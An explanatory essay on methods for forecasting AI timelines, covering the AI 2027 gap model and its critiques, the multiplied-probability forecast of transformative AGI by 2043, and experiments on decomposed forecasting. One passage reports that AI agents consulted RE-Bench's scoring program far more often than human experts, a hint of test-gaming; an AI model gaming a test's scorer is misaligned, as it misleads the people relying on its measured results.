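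FutureSearch's estimate was shorter than the other forecasters' for the first gap and longer for every later gap. Most of the disagreement therefore concerns gaps with little data. Lifland and Jurkovic say they had better evidence for time horizons and costs than for the rest.

For the first gap, Lifland assumed that a system that saturates RE-Bench could succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 2.7 hours, and that the first milestone requires raising that length to about 89 hours. Those five doublings take 15 months at his central estimate of three months each. The simulation, which also varies these figures, gives a median of 18 months.

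Each milestone keeps the previous one's requirements and adds another, so a system can't reach a later milestone before an earlier one. The times between milestones are therefore never negative and add up to the total by definition. The forecaster used the same approach for points earlier, estimating the gain from the document repair on the assumption that the chart repair had already happened. Here, the estimate for parallel projects covers only the time still needed once a system can handle month-long projects, large codebases and vague instructions. Lifland estimated 1.4 months because he thought such a system would already have most of the necessary skills.

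The sum is right only if the forecasters estimated the remaining time. Lifland tried to do this for engineering complexity. He first calculated six months from the growth in the amount of code, then halved that estimate because the other requirements would stay fixed.

For the feedback-loop estimate, Lifland first guessed that removing the automatic scoring from RE-Bench would delay progress by 1 to 18 months. He multiplied this by 2 to 10, because real projects are much harder to evaluate, then by 10% to 50%, because the earlier milestones would already have covered most of the difference. He asked the AI model o3-mini to combine the ranges and accepted its answer of 0.8 to 45 months. If the three ranges are independent and lognormal (a skewed distribution explained below), they give about 0.7 to 27 months, with a median of 4 months instead of the 6 implied by o3-mini's range.

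Jurkovic's reasoning led to a gap of 12 to 24 months, with the earlier milestones covering about half of it. That leaves 6 to 12 months, but Jurkovic's median was 3, partly because Jurkovic hoped that training on easily checked tasks would generalize to others. FutureSearch was much less optimistic, pointing out that AI agents had consulted RE-Bench's scoring program 25 to 37 times an hour, compared with about three for human experts.

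### Why the medians don't add up

The totals in the table are useful for comparing forecasters, but they aren't median forecasts of the total delay. *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*, a post critical of the forecast, adds the medians and says in a footnote that this probably isn't valid.

Suppose two gaps each take 1, 3 or 9 months with equal probability, independently of each other. Each has a median of 3 months, so the medians add up to 6. But the median total is 10 months, because five of the nine equally likely combinations include a 9-month delay and so take at least 10 months. A 9-month delay is 6 months above the median, while a 1-month delay is only 2 months below it, so one long delay makes the total exceed 6 months even when the other gap is short.

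Means can be added. In this example, each gap has a mean of 4.3 months and the total has a mean of 8.7. Lifland and Jurkovic used lognormal distributions for every gap except the first, which means that the logarithm of the delay follows a bell curve. If the median is m and the 80% range runs from L to U, then

mean = m × exp(σ²/2), where σ = ln(U/L) / 2.563.

Lifland's feedback-loop gap has a median of 6 months and a range of 0.8 to 45, so σ is 1.57 and the mean is about 21 months. The medians of his six lognormal gaps add up to 24.5 months, and the means add up to 68. The means depend heavily on the chance of extremely long delays, which the forecasters didn't estimate directly but which follows from the shape of the distribution they chose.

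The simulation draws a length for every gap, adds the lengths, and repeats this thousands of times, instead of adding the medians. The draws for different gaps have a correlation of 0.7, because if one gap proves harder than expected, the others probably will too.

As with scores, correlation changes the median and spread of the total but not its mean. If the two gaps in the example always take equally long, the total is 2, 6 or 18 months. The median falls from 10 months to 6, and the chance of the longest total rises from one in nine to one in three. With perfect correlation, every percentile of the total is the sum of the same percentiles of the gaps. Adding Lifland's medians would then give the median total, and the 80% range for all seven gaps would run from 6 months to almost 25 years.

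### Parallel work and unknown gaps

Developers don't wait to cross one gap before starting on the next. If they worked on all the gaps at once, starting at RE-Bench saturation, the total delay would be the longest single delay instead of the sum. In the example with two independent gaps, this lowers the median only from 10 months to 9. If the two gaps always take equally long, it lowers the median from 6 months to 3. So the more correlated the gaps are, the more it matters whether developers cross them in sequence or in parallel.

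Developers can work on several gaps at once, even though the milestones are in sequence. Early progress on a later gap should reduce the estimate for that gap. This progress is hard to judge for cost and speed, since prices fall while developers work on everything else. Lifland's estimate of 6.9 months for the cost and speed gap assumes that the first system to reach the previous milestone costs as much as a human engineer. In the simpler model, he and Jurkovic reduced this estimate to 4 months because AI systems were already cheaper and faster than people on METR's tasks.

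The last entry covers gaps that nobody listed. It accounts for 9% of Jurkovic's total, 13% of Lifland's and 20% of FutureSearch's. FutureSearch published the same explanation for this entry as for feedback loops. This may be a copying error, but if it isn't, some of the 14.7 months probably come from counting the same obstacle twice.

*AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* suggests correcting the whole forecast for people's tendency to underestimate how long large projects take. Daniel Kokotajlo, another AI 2027 author, called this reasonable to the extent that the method resembles project planning, but wanted to think more about how close the resemblance is. Lifland gave the correction little weight because it would have pushed his earlier forecasts even later, and he now thinks they were already too late. His median date for artificial general intelligence had moved from about 2060 to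 2031 in three years.

The post also argues that confidence in the total should be much lower than confidence in any single guess, because the guesses follow one another. This is a stronger objection to multiplying probabilities than to adding delays. When errors in a sum are independent, some cancel and the relative uncertainty falls, but they don't cancel if every estimate is too short for the same reason.

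### How research speed-ups shorten the total

The model assumes that AI systems increasingly help develop their successors, so developers cross the later gaps faster. It also assumes that half of AI progress in 2024 came from better algorithms and half from more computation. By the time systems saturate RE-Bench, algorithmic progress is 5% to 60% faster than in 2024. When a superhuman coder arrives, algorithmic progress is 8.5 times as fast as in 2024 in Lifland's median estimate and 5.5 times as fast in Jurkovic's. Between those points, the speed rises exponentially with the share of the total gap that developers have crossed.

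If D is the total gap in months at the 2024 pace, and the speed of algorithmic progress rises from v₀ to v₁, then

calendar months = 2D × [1 − ln((1 + v₁)/(1 + v₀)) / ln(v₁/v₀)].

With Lifland's central values of 1.17 and 8.5, overall progress starts at 1.09 times its 2024 speed and ends at 4.75 times that speed. Calendar time is about 0.51 × D, so 42.5 months shrink to about 22.

Because the speed depends on the share of the total gap closed so far, adding 10 months of difficulty at the end would also slow developers at every earlier stage. This is hard to justify, because an AI tool that can handle large codebases should be equally useful to researchers whether the remaining gaps take one year or five.

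The full simulation also halves the growth of computing power from 2029, slows the growth of the research workforce from about 2028, and subtracts about a month because companies have better models internally than they release. Lifland's median date for a superhuman coder was December 2028, Jurkovic's was 2027 and FutureSearch's was 2032. Lifland's 80% range ran from December 2025 to beyond 2050.

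### titotal's critique

In mid-2025, a computational physicist who writes as titotal published a long critique of the forecast and its code. Running Lifland's version without research speed-ups moved the median four years later, which meant that much of the result depended on a feedback effect that had little evidence. titotal also ran the speed-up formula backwards and found that it implied AI progress was already 66% faster than in 2022. By Jurkovic's own estimate, AI tools had made algorithmic progress only 3% to 30% faster.

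Another objection was that the simulation did not use the curve fitted to RE-Bench scores, but the forecasters' own date ranges. titotal first called the published explanation false, then withdrew that claim after finding the ranges in a table, but still considered the explanation misleading. When titotal fitted the curve without choosing a ceiling in advance, it levelled off near the existing scores.

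Lifland and Kokotajlo replied that this ceiling of about 0.5 made no sense because the reference solutions already scored 1. They also defended adjusting a fitted curve by judgement. They seem right on both points. However, a reader could easily have thought that the curve produced the dates, and they agreed to make this clearer.

titotal's most damaging point about the structure was that the RE-Bench step is unnecessary and conflicts with other estimates. The simulation already has data on time horizons in early 2025, but it jumps to an uncertain later date and guesses the time horizon and doubling time again. In Lifland's version, the 80% time horizon rises from 15 minutes to about 2.7 hours over the roughly 1.8 years before saturation. That is one doubling every 6.3 months. He estimated the doubling time at 4.5 months in early 2025 and 3 months after saturation, so the model has progress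 slow down and then speed up again for no stated reason.

The engineering gap had a similar conflict. Lifland again used a doubling time of 3 months, but in the version of the model where each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, the doubling time would have fallen to about 1.8 months by then.

Lifland and Kokotajlo paid titotal $500 for finding mistakes. They conceded that the model might be better without RE-Bench, which they had included before METR published its time-horizon data. They hadn't examined the criticism of the speed-ups closely, but said the effect still seemed reasonable. They defended the model in general by arguing that nobody had a better one, and that leaving out important factors because the data are poor would also cause errors. They still considered a superhuman coder by 2027 a serious possibility.

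The gaps got less attention. titotal, a physicist, didn't feel qualified to judge their sizes but objected that nobody can check guesses about systems that don't exist yet. Lifland and Jurkovic had defined the milestones so that someone could eventually test them, but the benchmarks needed for those tests didn't exist either.

### Does the slowest part of research limit the speed-up?

Amdahl's law is a rule from computing about jobs in which only some parts can go faster. If a fraction f of the work stays at its original speed and the rest becomes s times faster, the whole job becomes

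1 / (f + (1 − f)/s)

times faster. This can't exceed 1/f, however large s is.

*AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl’s Law* applies Amdahl's law to AI research, which includes collecting data, designing tests and managing training runs as well as writing code. A reply to a comment titled *Couldn’t the Amdahl’s Law argument work in the opposite direction* gives an example with 200 activities, in which AI is vastly better than people at 150, moderately better at 40, and little help with the other 10. If those 10 make up 1% of the work, research can become at most 100 times faster.

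The objection matters most for later stages of the AI 2027 scenario, which assume speed-ups of 25 to 2,000 times. Lifland's speed-up of 8.5 times for a superhuman coder is possible as long as less than about 12% of algorithmic research stays at human speed.

In the model, AI speeds up progress in algorithms but not growth in computation, which accounts for the other half of progress. If algorithmic progress becomes 8.5 times faster, the model averages the two rates, 8.5 and 1, to get an overall speedup of 4.75. If the two halves were consecutive steps in a single job, the overall speedup would be only 1.8. Averaging is reasonable if better algorithms and more computation improve AI systems at the same time, but less so if researchers have to wait for computers to run their experiments.

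Ryan Greenblatt, an AI researcher, replied that the milestones are defined by AI's weakest relevant ability. A superhuman coder must outperform human engineers at every engineering task, including the one that would otherwise hold up the rest. *Updates from Comments on "AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law"* accepts this and withdraws the claim that Amdahl's law would limit progress once each milestone is reached. It adds that such demanding milestones might take longer to reach. An activity that AI can't accelerate would then lengthen the gap instead of reducing the speed-up.

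That reply doesn't cover the period between milestones, when a system is still weak at some tasks. In the model, research speeds up smoothly during this period, but most of the speedup might come only after the last weakness disappears. If so, the calendar time would be longer even if every gap estimate were correct.

### From seven gaps to one threshold

In a May 2025 update, Lifland moved his median for the benchmarks-and-gaps model from December 2028 to March 2030. The largest change, which allowed for diminishing returns to research, added 8 months. The seven changes he lists add up to 13 months, although the median moved by 15. He explains that each figure comes from a separate set of 5,000 simulations and may be off by a month or two.

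The model's successor, described in AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), predicts when AI could replace a company's entire coding staff, a milestone called Automated Coder. Instead of listing gaps, it extends the trend in METR's time horizons, as a function of computation and research effort, up to a horizon that the forecaster considers sufficient.

That horizon now has to account for large codebases, vague goals and every other difference between METR's tasks and real work, as it did in the simpler April 2025 model. Lifland thought a system able to do six months of real work would be enough, but he required a horizon of 10 years on METR's tasks, with an 80% range from one month to 1,200 years. Removing the list of gaps simplified the model but didn't resolve the uncertainty about them. In December, Kokotajlo was still unsure whether the right figure was one month or 100 years.

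With Lifland's median estimates, the new model put a superhuman coder in December 2031, about three years later than the original benchmarks-and-gaps median. The AI Futures Project compares the new model in detail only with the simpler model, which had put the date five years earlier. It attributes two of those years to smaller research speed-ups before a superhuman coder arrives. The old model had ignored diminishing returns, and a programming error had made the speed-ups rise too quickly. Both problems support titotal's doubts about the speed-ups. Another year came from treating computation for experiments as a limit on research, as the objection from Amdahl's law would suggest. Slower growth in computing power and staff added a fourth year, and revised estimates, mostly of how time horizons grow, added the fifth.

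The new model is also sensitive to its assumptions. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) counts 33 parameters in it and reports that one of them could move the Automated Coder date from 2028 to 2049. This parameter controls whether successive doublings of the time horizon become easier.

The forecasts moved earlier again in 2026. According to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder went from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's moved by a similar amount. One reason was a new version of METR's measurements.

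A later 2026 update from the AI Futures Project added two other ways to estimate the date, based on AI companies' revenue and on how much AI speeds up their engineers. In the simplest version of the second method, the speed-up minus one doubles at a constant rate. Kokotajlo estimated a present speed-up of 2 times, a doubling time of 5 months and a required speed-up of 20 times. The speed-up minus one must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂(19) ≈ 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months. Since engineers use AI on real projects, their current speed-up already reflects the difficulties that forecasters tried to measure one by one with the old list.

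All three methods gave similar dates. The forecasters say the agreement makes them somewhat more confident, but acknowledge they may have unconsciously chosen estimates that confirmed their existing views.

The only gap that clearly remains is the one for unknown causes, which forecasters now add by judgement after running the model. In December 2025, Lifland moved his median for an Automated Coder from late 2030 to mid-2032, mainly to allow for unknown errors in the model and possible shortages of data. He had made a similar adjustment in April 2025, moving his superhuman-coder forecast from December 2028 to 2030, and later judged the adjusted date more plausible.

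Forecasters who extrapolate the trend in engineers' speed-up can also miss a bottleneck that hasn't started to matter much. One of the forecasters suggests that AI systems' judgement and alignment may improve more slowly than their technical skill. If engineers need both, the speed-up will grow more slowly once judgement and alignment become the main limit. Forecasters who list the gaps could add a delay for this possibility before any slowdown appeared in the data.

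## Multiplying probabilities: the forecast of transformative AGI by 2043

In the AI 2027 model, a gap that is hard to close makes the forecast date later. A forecaster can instead fix the date and estimate the chance that developers will have closed every gap by then. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023) does this with ten conditions and estimates a 0.4% chance that all of them will be met. At the time, Ari Allyn-Feuer worked on AI at the drug company GSK, and Ted Sanders was a research engineer at OpenAI with a doctorate in applied physics.

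Allyn-Feuer and Sanders wrote the essay for a contest held by Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organization. The contest defined AGI roughly as AI that people can quickly and affordably train to do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less. They call this "transformative AGI" because it is much harder to achieve than AI that matches people but costs too much, or AI that is cheap but good at only some tasks. Each probability in the table assumes that all the conditions above it hold.

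| Condition | Probability | Product so far |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Algorithms for transformative AGI exist | 60% | 60% |
| AGI can learn faster than people | 40% | 24% |
| Running it costs less than $25 an hour per human equivalent | 16% | 3.8% |
| Cheap, good robots exist in large numbers | 60% | 2.3% |
| Production of chips and power grows massively | 46% | 1.1% |
| Regulation doesn't derail progress | 70% | 0.74% |
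| AI itself doesn't cause a delay | 90% | 0.67% |
| Wars don't derail progress | 70% | 0.47% |
| Pandemics don't derail progress | 90% | 0.42% |
| Severe depressions don't derail progress | 95% | 0.40% |

Adding contributions wouldn't work here, because meeting only nine of the ten conditions produces no gain. In the exact formula for expected gain, G(S) is 1 if S contains all ten conditions and 0 otherwise, so the expected gain is the probability that all ten hold. As long as at least two conditions are missing, meeting any one of them alone produces no gain, so an additive estimate would be zero.

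### What each probability has to assume

For two conditions, the rule is

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A).

The 46% is the chance that the world will massively expand chip and power production by 2043 if AGI already runs for less than $25 an hour. Companies would then have a strong reason to build factories and power stations, and Allyn-Feuer and Sanders say their estimate would be substantially lower without that condition. The forecaster also has to account for what made AGI cheap. If the cause was much more efficient chips, for instance, the world may need fewer new factories.

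Suppose, as an invented example, that technology will advance either quickly or slowly, with equal probability. Each of two conditions has a 90% chance of holding if progress is quick and a 30% chance if it's slow, so each has a 60% chance overall. Multiplying 60% by 60% gives 36%. But if the first condition holds, quick progress is three times as likely as slow progress, which raises the probability of the second condition to 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.3 = 75%. The correct probability that both hold is 0.6 × 0.75 = 45%.

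Conditioning can also lower a probability. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders think a world on course for transformative AGI would have a higher risk of disruption from regulation, war and engineered pandemics, but a lower risk from natural pandemics.

The 70% for wars is the chance that no war delays transformative AGI past 2043, in a world otherwise on track to reach it by then. It includes cases where a severe war happens but doesn't cause such a delay, since Allyn-Feuer and Sanders put the chance of a severe war by 2042 at 40%. They expect transformative AGI, if it comes by 2043, to come near the end of the period, when a delay of a few years would be enough to miss the deadline.

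In the online discussion of the essay, the AI researcher Richard Ngo objected that the war estimate relied heavily on an invasion of Taiwan, where one company makes nearly all advanced AI chips. If chip production had already grown massively, Taiwan would probably matter much less. Sanders called this a great criticism and said the estimate might have been too influenced by where factories are today. Ngo made a similar point about regulation, arguing that strict rules would probably slow algorithms and hardware too, so they are less likely in a world that satisfies the first five conditions.

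### The multiple-stage fallacy

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of AI, describes a general form of this problem in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*. He uses the example of the election forecaster Nate Silver, who listed six stages at which Donald Trump's campaign for the 2016 Republican nomination might fail. An even chance of passing each stage would give Trump less than a 2% chance of the nomination, but he won it. Yudkowsky suspects that Silver estimated the later stages from his original view of Trump, without taking into account that Trump would have to have won the earlier stages to reach them.

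A forecaster can know the rule about conditional probabilities and still adjust too little. With five conditions like the two in the invented example, multiplying the unadjusted 60% figures gives 8%, but the true chance that all five hold is 30%. If the first four hold, progress is almost certainly quick, so the fifth should get 89%. Few people would be comfortable giving such a high probability to an event they first considered 60% likely.

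That reluctance is also why the number of stages matters. Splitting a condition into parts shouldn't change its probability. A condition with a 60% chance could be split into three steps with about an 84% chance each. But if a cautious forecaster gives each step 75%, the condition's probability falls to 42%, and further splitting can lower it more.

A list of stages can also leave out other ways to reach the goal. If a stage is optional, its probability doesn't belong in the product.

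None of this makes multiplication invalid. The chain rule is a theorem, and several things really are less likely to happen together than any one of them is to happen alone. Anyone who accepts the essay's 16% for running costs must put the total at 16% or less, even if every other condition is certain. Jeff Kaufman, whose estimate of the chance that cryonics will work was another of Yudkowsky's targets, replied in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016). Kaufman had used conditional probabilities, and thought two examples were too few to establish a fallacy. Businesses routinely multiply the shares of customers who get through each step of a sale, and Kaufman says this works much better than guessing the final share directly. That is useful evidence for multiplication, but a business can measure its steps on thousands of customers. Nobody has a record of past transitions to AGI, so the choice of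 stages and the size of each adjustment are left to judgement. (Psychologists have tested whether breaking up a question helps people judge it.)

*Multiple stages of fallacy* (2023) argues that staged estimates tend to be too low, but suggests that people blame this too much on missing alternatives. The post states 75% confidence in its claims.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders anticipated the objection. They write that any framework with ten probabilities is "almost fated to produce low odds", ask whether they neglected parallel paths or failed to condition fully, and conclude that they did neither. The invented example gives some reason to doubt that they conditioned fully, because a forecaster can adjust in the right direction but by far too little. Sanders's concession about Taiwan suggests that this happened at least once.

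### What the 60% and 40% were probabilities of

The longest exchange in the discussion was about the first two numbers. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, asked whether the 60% meant a 40% chance that no algorithm available by 2043 could produce AGI with any amount of computation. Sanders replied that the 60% referred to learning nearly any human task with *realistic* amounts of time and computation.

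Christiano thought this made the number harder to interpret. More computation can make up for worse algorithms, so whether an algorithm is good enough depends on the budget, which already appears in the third condition. Christiano added that AGI for less than $25 an hour seemed by itself to imply most of the conclusion, so it wasn't clear what the other factors added.

The 40% estimate concerned learning speed. Christiano pointed out that people learn most physical skills within ten years, and that developers can run tens of thousands of copies of an AI system in parallel. Even if 10,000 copies cut the time only tenfold, training would take about a year. Another reader noted that every doctor must attend medical school, whereas an AI system that has learned medicine can be copied.

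Sanders agreed that learning speed wouldn't be an obstacle if AGI already existed. But it becomes one if the algorithms arrive late. If AGI arrived in 2038, only about four years would be left to train it for nearly every job. Sanders also doubted that parallel copies would help much when an AI system has to learn from the real world. AlphaZero, which taught itself board games, could play millions of games because a computer can simulate the board and determine who won. A self-driving car has to drive on real roads, and people have to check many of its mistakes.

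Christiano's reply to the car example seems to me the strongest part of the exchange, if read as a point about double counting. The essay argues that algorithms are inadequate, computation is too expensive and learning is slow. Any one of these could explain why self-driving cars took so long, so the same delay can't count in full as evidence for all three. This is the same problem as overlap, except that the forecaster counts one piece of evidence several times instead of one failed task.

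Christiano also compared the method to estimating the chance that the sum of five random quantities is above average by calculating the chance that all five are. If the quantities are independent and follow bell curves, the sum is above average half the time, but all five are above average only 1/32 of the time, or about 3%. A high quantity can offset a low one, just as excellent algorithms could make up for expensive chips. Sanders answered that the comparison didn't apply because the estimates were conditional. Christiano replied that conditioning doesn't help if a shortfall in one factor makes AGI harder but not impossible.

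I think Christiano is right about the general point, though the essay allows for some trade-offs. Its 16% estimate averages over a wide range of possible computing needs, including those of systems much more efficient than the human brain, as Christiano acknowledged after reading further. The fixed thresholds elsewhere in the list are harder to defend because, for example, cleverer AI could presumably manage with clumsier robots, and more efficient AI would need fewer chips.

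### How much the answer depends on the inputs

If all ten conditions were equally likely, each would need a probability of about 0.58 to produce the essay's answer. Modest changes to that probability would change the answer a lot.

| Probability of each condition | Chance that all ten hold |
| --- | --- |
| 0.58 | 0.4% |
| 0.7 | 2.8% |
| 0.8 | 11% |
| 0.9 | 35% |
| 0.95 | 60% |

Adding ten percentage points to each of the essay's own estimates, capping each at 100%, multiplies their product by nearly six, from 0.4% to 2.3%. In the illustrative forecast of the AGI score, the same change to every solve probability would raise the expected score from 90.2 to 94.5. A small bias shared by all the estimates therefore changes a product by a much larger factor than it changes a sum.

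Changing one number has less effect. The essay estimates that the brain performs 10²⁰ to 10²¹ operations per second, which several readers thought far too high. Sanders said that an estimate 10 to 100 times lower would raise the 16% to between 26% and 36%. The total probability would still be only 0.6% to 0.9%.

The definition matters more. One reader argued that the contest was really about AI that could threaten humanity, and that such AI might not need to be cheap or have robots. Dropping those two conditions gives 4%, and also dropping the condition that chips and power expand gives 9%. These figures answer a different question from the original, but a reader who sees "AGI" in the headline could easily have the weaker definition in mind. Sanders thought AGI by 2043 was much more likely than transformative AGI by then.

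### Adding a second route

If the goal can be reached without satisfying the whole list, the calculation becomes

P(goal) = P(list holds) + P(list fails) × P(another route works, given that the list fails).

If the listed steps have a 0.4% chance of all happening, and another route has a 5% chance of succeeding when they don't, the total probability is 0.4% + 99.6% × 5% ≈ 5.4%. Almost all of that comes from the route that the original forecast left out.

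Allowing an alternative to just one condition raises the total probability much less. Suppose that, in half of the cases without cheap robots, AI could get physical work done by giving instructions to people. The probability of the robot condition would rise from 60% to 80%, and the total from 0.4% to 0.53%. Sanders rejected this alternative because people would still be doing the work that transformative AGI is supposed to automate.

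Ngo proposed a wider correction, because the essay includes five kinds of event that could derail progress but none that could put it back on track. Ngo suggested three: an international race to build AGI, scientific breakthroughs by an expensive superhuman AI, and an investment boom fed by rapid economic growth. If each has an independent 5% chance of bringing transformative AGI by the 2043 deadline when it would otherwise be missed, the chance that at least one does so is 14.3%, and the total probability of meeting the deadline rises to 14.5%. If each has a 1% chance, the total is 3.3%.

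Ngo admitted that it might be harder to rescue a world that would miss the deadline than to derail one that would meet it. By the essay's numbers, a world that meets the deadline probably does so narrowly, while one that misses it may be decades late. Sanders still called it "very reasonable" to include events that could rescue a late world, and accepted that they would produce much higher numbers.

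Sanders and Christiano disagreed most about the route in which AI speeds up AI research. Christiano expected this to bring AGI much closer, with better robots and chips following from the same research. Sanders expected AI to keep raising productivity at roughly the pace of earlier software tools. If AI automated half the work at a company with 400 employees, they could do the work of 800, but Sanders didn't consider this path-breaking because computing power for experiments would then become the limit. His argument is close to the objection from Amdahl's law. Kokotajlo's 2026 estimate that AI already makes engineers about twice as fast doesn't settle the disagreement, because Sanders had described a doubling, and he and Christiano disagree about what happens when the speed-up is much larger.

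### The technical conditions in late 2026

Since 2023, AI systems have come much closer to meeting the first condition, the ability to learn nearly any human task, as the FrontierMath scores show. But GPT-6 Astra doesn't meet it yet, because it still misses nearly half of the visual questions that people answer at a glance.

Learning speed has also improved. When its reasoning was kept, GPT-6 Astra worked out the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3 in about as few actions as people need. Sanders expected AI to learn quickly on tasks like these, which run on a computer that also keeps score. The games don't test whether AI could learn to teach children to swim, another of Sanders's examples.

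The cost condition is hard to check before transformative AGI exists. GPT-4 could write text for much less than $25 an hour in 2023, but the limit applies to nearly all human work, including jobs that AI can't yet do at any price. Scores in mathematics and games are also weak evidence about the supply of robots, chips and electricity.

If a forecaster treats the first two conditions as certain, the total rises from 0.4% to 1.7%. If the cost condition is certain too, it rises to 10.4%. Those increases are probably too small, because each condition is yes-or-no and ignores when it is met. Algorithms that arrive in 2028 leave ten more years than algorithms that arrive in 2038 to train the systems, build factories and recover from a war or a depression. A forecaster who sees an early success should therefore raise the later probabilities too. The deadline accounts for much of the original pessimism.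 Sanders guessed about 3% for 2053, and the essay's estimate for 2100 is 41%.

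## Experiments on whether decomposition improves forecasts

Yudkowsky's criticism of staged forecasts and Kaufman's defence of them both rely on a few examples. Researchers can get better evidence by asking some people to forecast in parts and others to forecast the whole, then comparing their errors. They have mostly run such experiments on time series (quantities measured at regular intervals), factual quantities and news events, not on AI benchmarks.

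The experiment closest to adding up bottlenecks is in *Forecasting support systems for the incorporation of event information* (Webby, O'Connor and Edmundson, 2005). People forecast a time series that was sometimes disturbed by several special events at once. They were more accurate when they had to estimate each event's effect separately than when they estimated the combined effect. Webby and his co-authors expected the benefit to be greatest when people had the most information to deal with, but it was no greater then. So the experiment gives no reason to think that a list of 15 bottlenecks helps more than a list of 5.

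*Decomposition; a strategy for judgemental forecasting* (Edmundson, 1990) tested a graphical tool called GRAFFECT. The user models the trend in a time series, then the seasonal pattern, then whatever remains. The program removes each component from the data after the user models it, then recombines them all at the end. The resulting forecasts were significantly more accurate than unaided judgement, and they also beat exponential smoothing, a standard statistical method, applied to seasonally adjusted data. Removing each component before estimating the next keeps the user from counting the same movement twice. A forecaster of benchmark scores does something similar by estimating what a document repair would add after the chart repair is in place.

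In both experiments, people could learn from the history of the series. Someone forecasting benchmark scores has no comparable record of how past fixes to a bottleneck such as visual perception affected scores. Repair experiments are the nearest substitute.

*The Design Features of Forecasting Support Systems and their Effectiveness* (Fildes, Goodwin and Lawrence, 2003) also reviews evidence that people given a statistical forecast often ignore it when they adjust for a special event, such as a sales promotion, even if it predicts the underlying pattern well. In one experiment, people who had to give a reason for each adjustment made fewer harmful ones and still made the useful ones. A forecaster who adjusts a benchmark trend for particular bottlenecks could likewise give a reason for each adjustment.

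### Estimating unknown quantities

In *Judgmental Decomposition*, MacGregor and Armstrong (1994) recruited 280 people to estimate ten quantities. They randomly assigned each person to estimate the quantities directly or to estimate several parts that multiply to give the answer. They measured errors as ratios, so an error of 2 means the estimate was twice or half the correct figure. The table gives the geometric mean of these ratios.

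| Quantity | Correct answer | Error of direct estimates | Error when estimated in parts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Circumference of a 50-cent coin | 3.71 inches | 1.82 | 1.41 |
| US presidents | 41 | 1.23 | 1.35 |
| Argentine immigrants to the US per year | 2,800 | 4.9 | 46.8 |
| Bank failures in 1993 | 4,004 | 10.5 | 19.5 |
| Area of the US in square miles | 3.5 million | 33.9 | 1.7 |
| Circulation of *TV Guide* | 16.9 million | 7.8 | 11.0 |
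| Pairs of athletic shoes made per year | 23.4 million | 20.0 | 15.9 |
| Car accidents per year | 24.1 million | 93.3 | 1.9 |
| Pairs of men's trousers made per year | 124 million | 17.4 | 10.0 |
| Bushels of wheat grown worldwide per year | 4.2 billion | 45.7 | 6.9 |

Splitting improved the estimates for five of the six largest quantities, though the improvements for shoes and trousers could easily be due to chance. MacGregor and Armstrong describe the median improvement for these six as roughly 20-fold, but they calculated it by subtracting one error ratio from the other. Dividing the ratios gives a median of about fourfold.

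Among the four smaller quantities, splitting clearly helped with the coin and hurt with the immigrants, while the other two differences weren't statistically significant. Earlier experiments had a similar pattern. In a 1988 study, splitting cut the typical error from 99.3 to 3.0 for six large and uncertain quantities, but raised it from 1.8 to 2.3 for five more familiar ones.

Benchmark scores are more like the smaller quantities. A forecaster who expects 60% when the result is 80% has an error ratio of only 1.33. The scale from 0 to 100 rules out most of the very large errors that splitting corrected in these experiments, so the fourfold improvement is a poor guide to how much listing bottlenecks can improve a forecast.

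### When the parts are harder than the whole

Splitting helps only if people can estimate the parts better than the total. In the question about Argentine immigrants, people's estimates of the parts varied as widely as their direct estimates of the answer, so multiplying the parts increased the disagreement. One part was the population of the United States, which the median participant got wrong by a factor of almost two. MacGregor and Armstrong had assumed people would know it.

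Goodwin and Wright warned in *Improving judgmental time series forecasting* (1993) that the parts can be more complex or less familiar than the whole, and that making many judgements can tire people out. Both problems are likely with benchmarks. A researcher may know how fast the record score has been rising but never have considered how many points better spatial reasoning would add. Ten bottlenecks also require ten solve probabilities and ten estimated gains, plus any estimates of how pairs of repairs interact.

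Another danger is that the errors all go in the same direction. In MacGregor and Armstrong's example, two factors that are each 20% too high make their product 44% too high. Adding contributions is safer, but a shared bias still doesn't cancel.

Suppose a forecaster lists ten bottlenecks, and the typical error in each contribution is 1 point. If the errors are independent and average zero, the typical error in the total is √10, or about 3.2 points. If the errors instead have a correlation of 0.5, the typical error in the total is about 7.4 points. If every contribution is 1 point too high, the forecast is 10 points too high. A forecaster who is too optimistic about AI progress in general will probably be too optimistic about most of the bottlenecks.

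MacGregor and Armstrong recommend a way to check whether decomposition helps without knowing the correct answer. Several people estimate both the whole quantity and its parts. If the estimates recombined from the parts vary more than the direct ones, the direct ones are preferable. Agreement doesn't guarantee accuracy, because the whole group can share a bias.

Splitting quantities into parts made people only slightly less overconfident in their answers. Those who estimated the quantities directly expected 38.9% of their answers to be within 10% of the truth, but only 10.9% were. Those who estimated parts expected 32.6%, still more than three times the 9.0% they achieved.

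### Causes that grow when listed and shrink when left out

Even a correct list can distort a forecast, because describing a cause in more detail makes it seem more likely. Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, asked students about the cause of a randomly chosen death in the United States. One group gave natural causes a probability of 58%. Another group judged the causes separately and gave 22% to heart disease, 18% to cancer and 33% to other natural causes, for a total of 73%. This effect, which psychologists call unpacking, was larger for unnatural causes, which got 32% as a single category and 53% in parts.

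Unpacking a bottleneck into more specific causes can inflate the forecast gain. Suppose a benchmark has 40 missing points and a forecaster attributes 58% of them, or 23 points, to perception. If the forecaster instead lists three kinds of perception error and their shares add up to 73%, the total attributed to perception rises to 29 points. With a solve probability of 0.5 for each, the expected score rises by 3 points, although nothing about the benchmark has changed. This is the reverse of the multiple-stage fallacy, in which splitting a chain of requirements makes the whole chain seem less likely. The effects run in opposite directions because any one of several causes can explain a failure, while every step in a chain has to succeed.

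A forecaster can detect some unpacking by estimating each group of causes as a whole before splitting it. Counting real failures is better still, because the forecaster then assigns each failed task to a cause for a reason that others can check.

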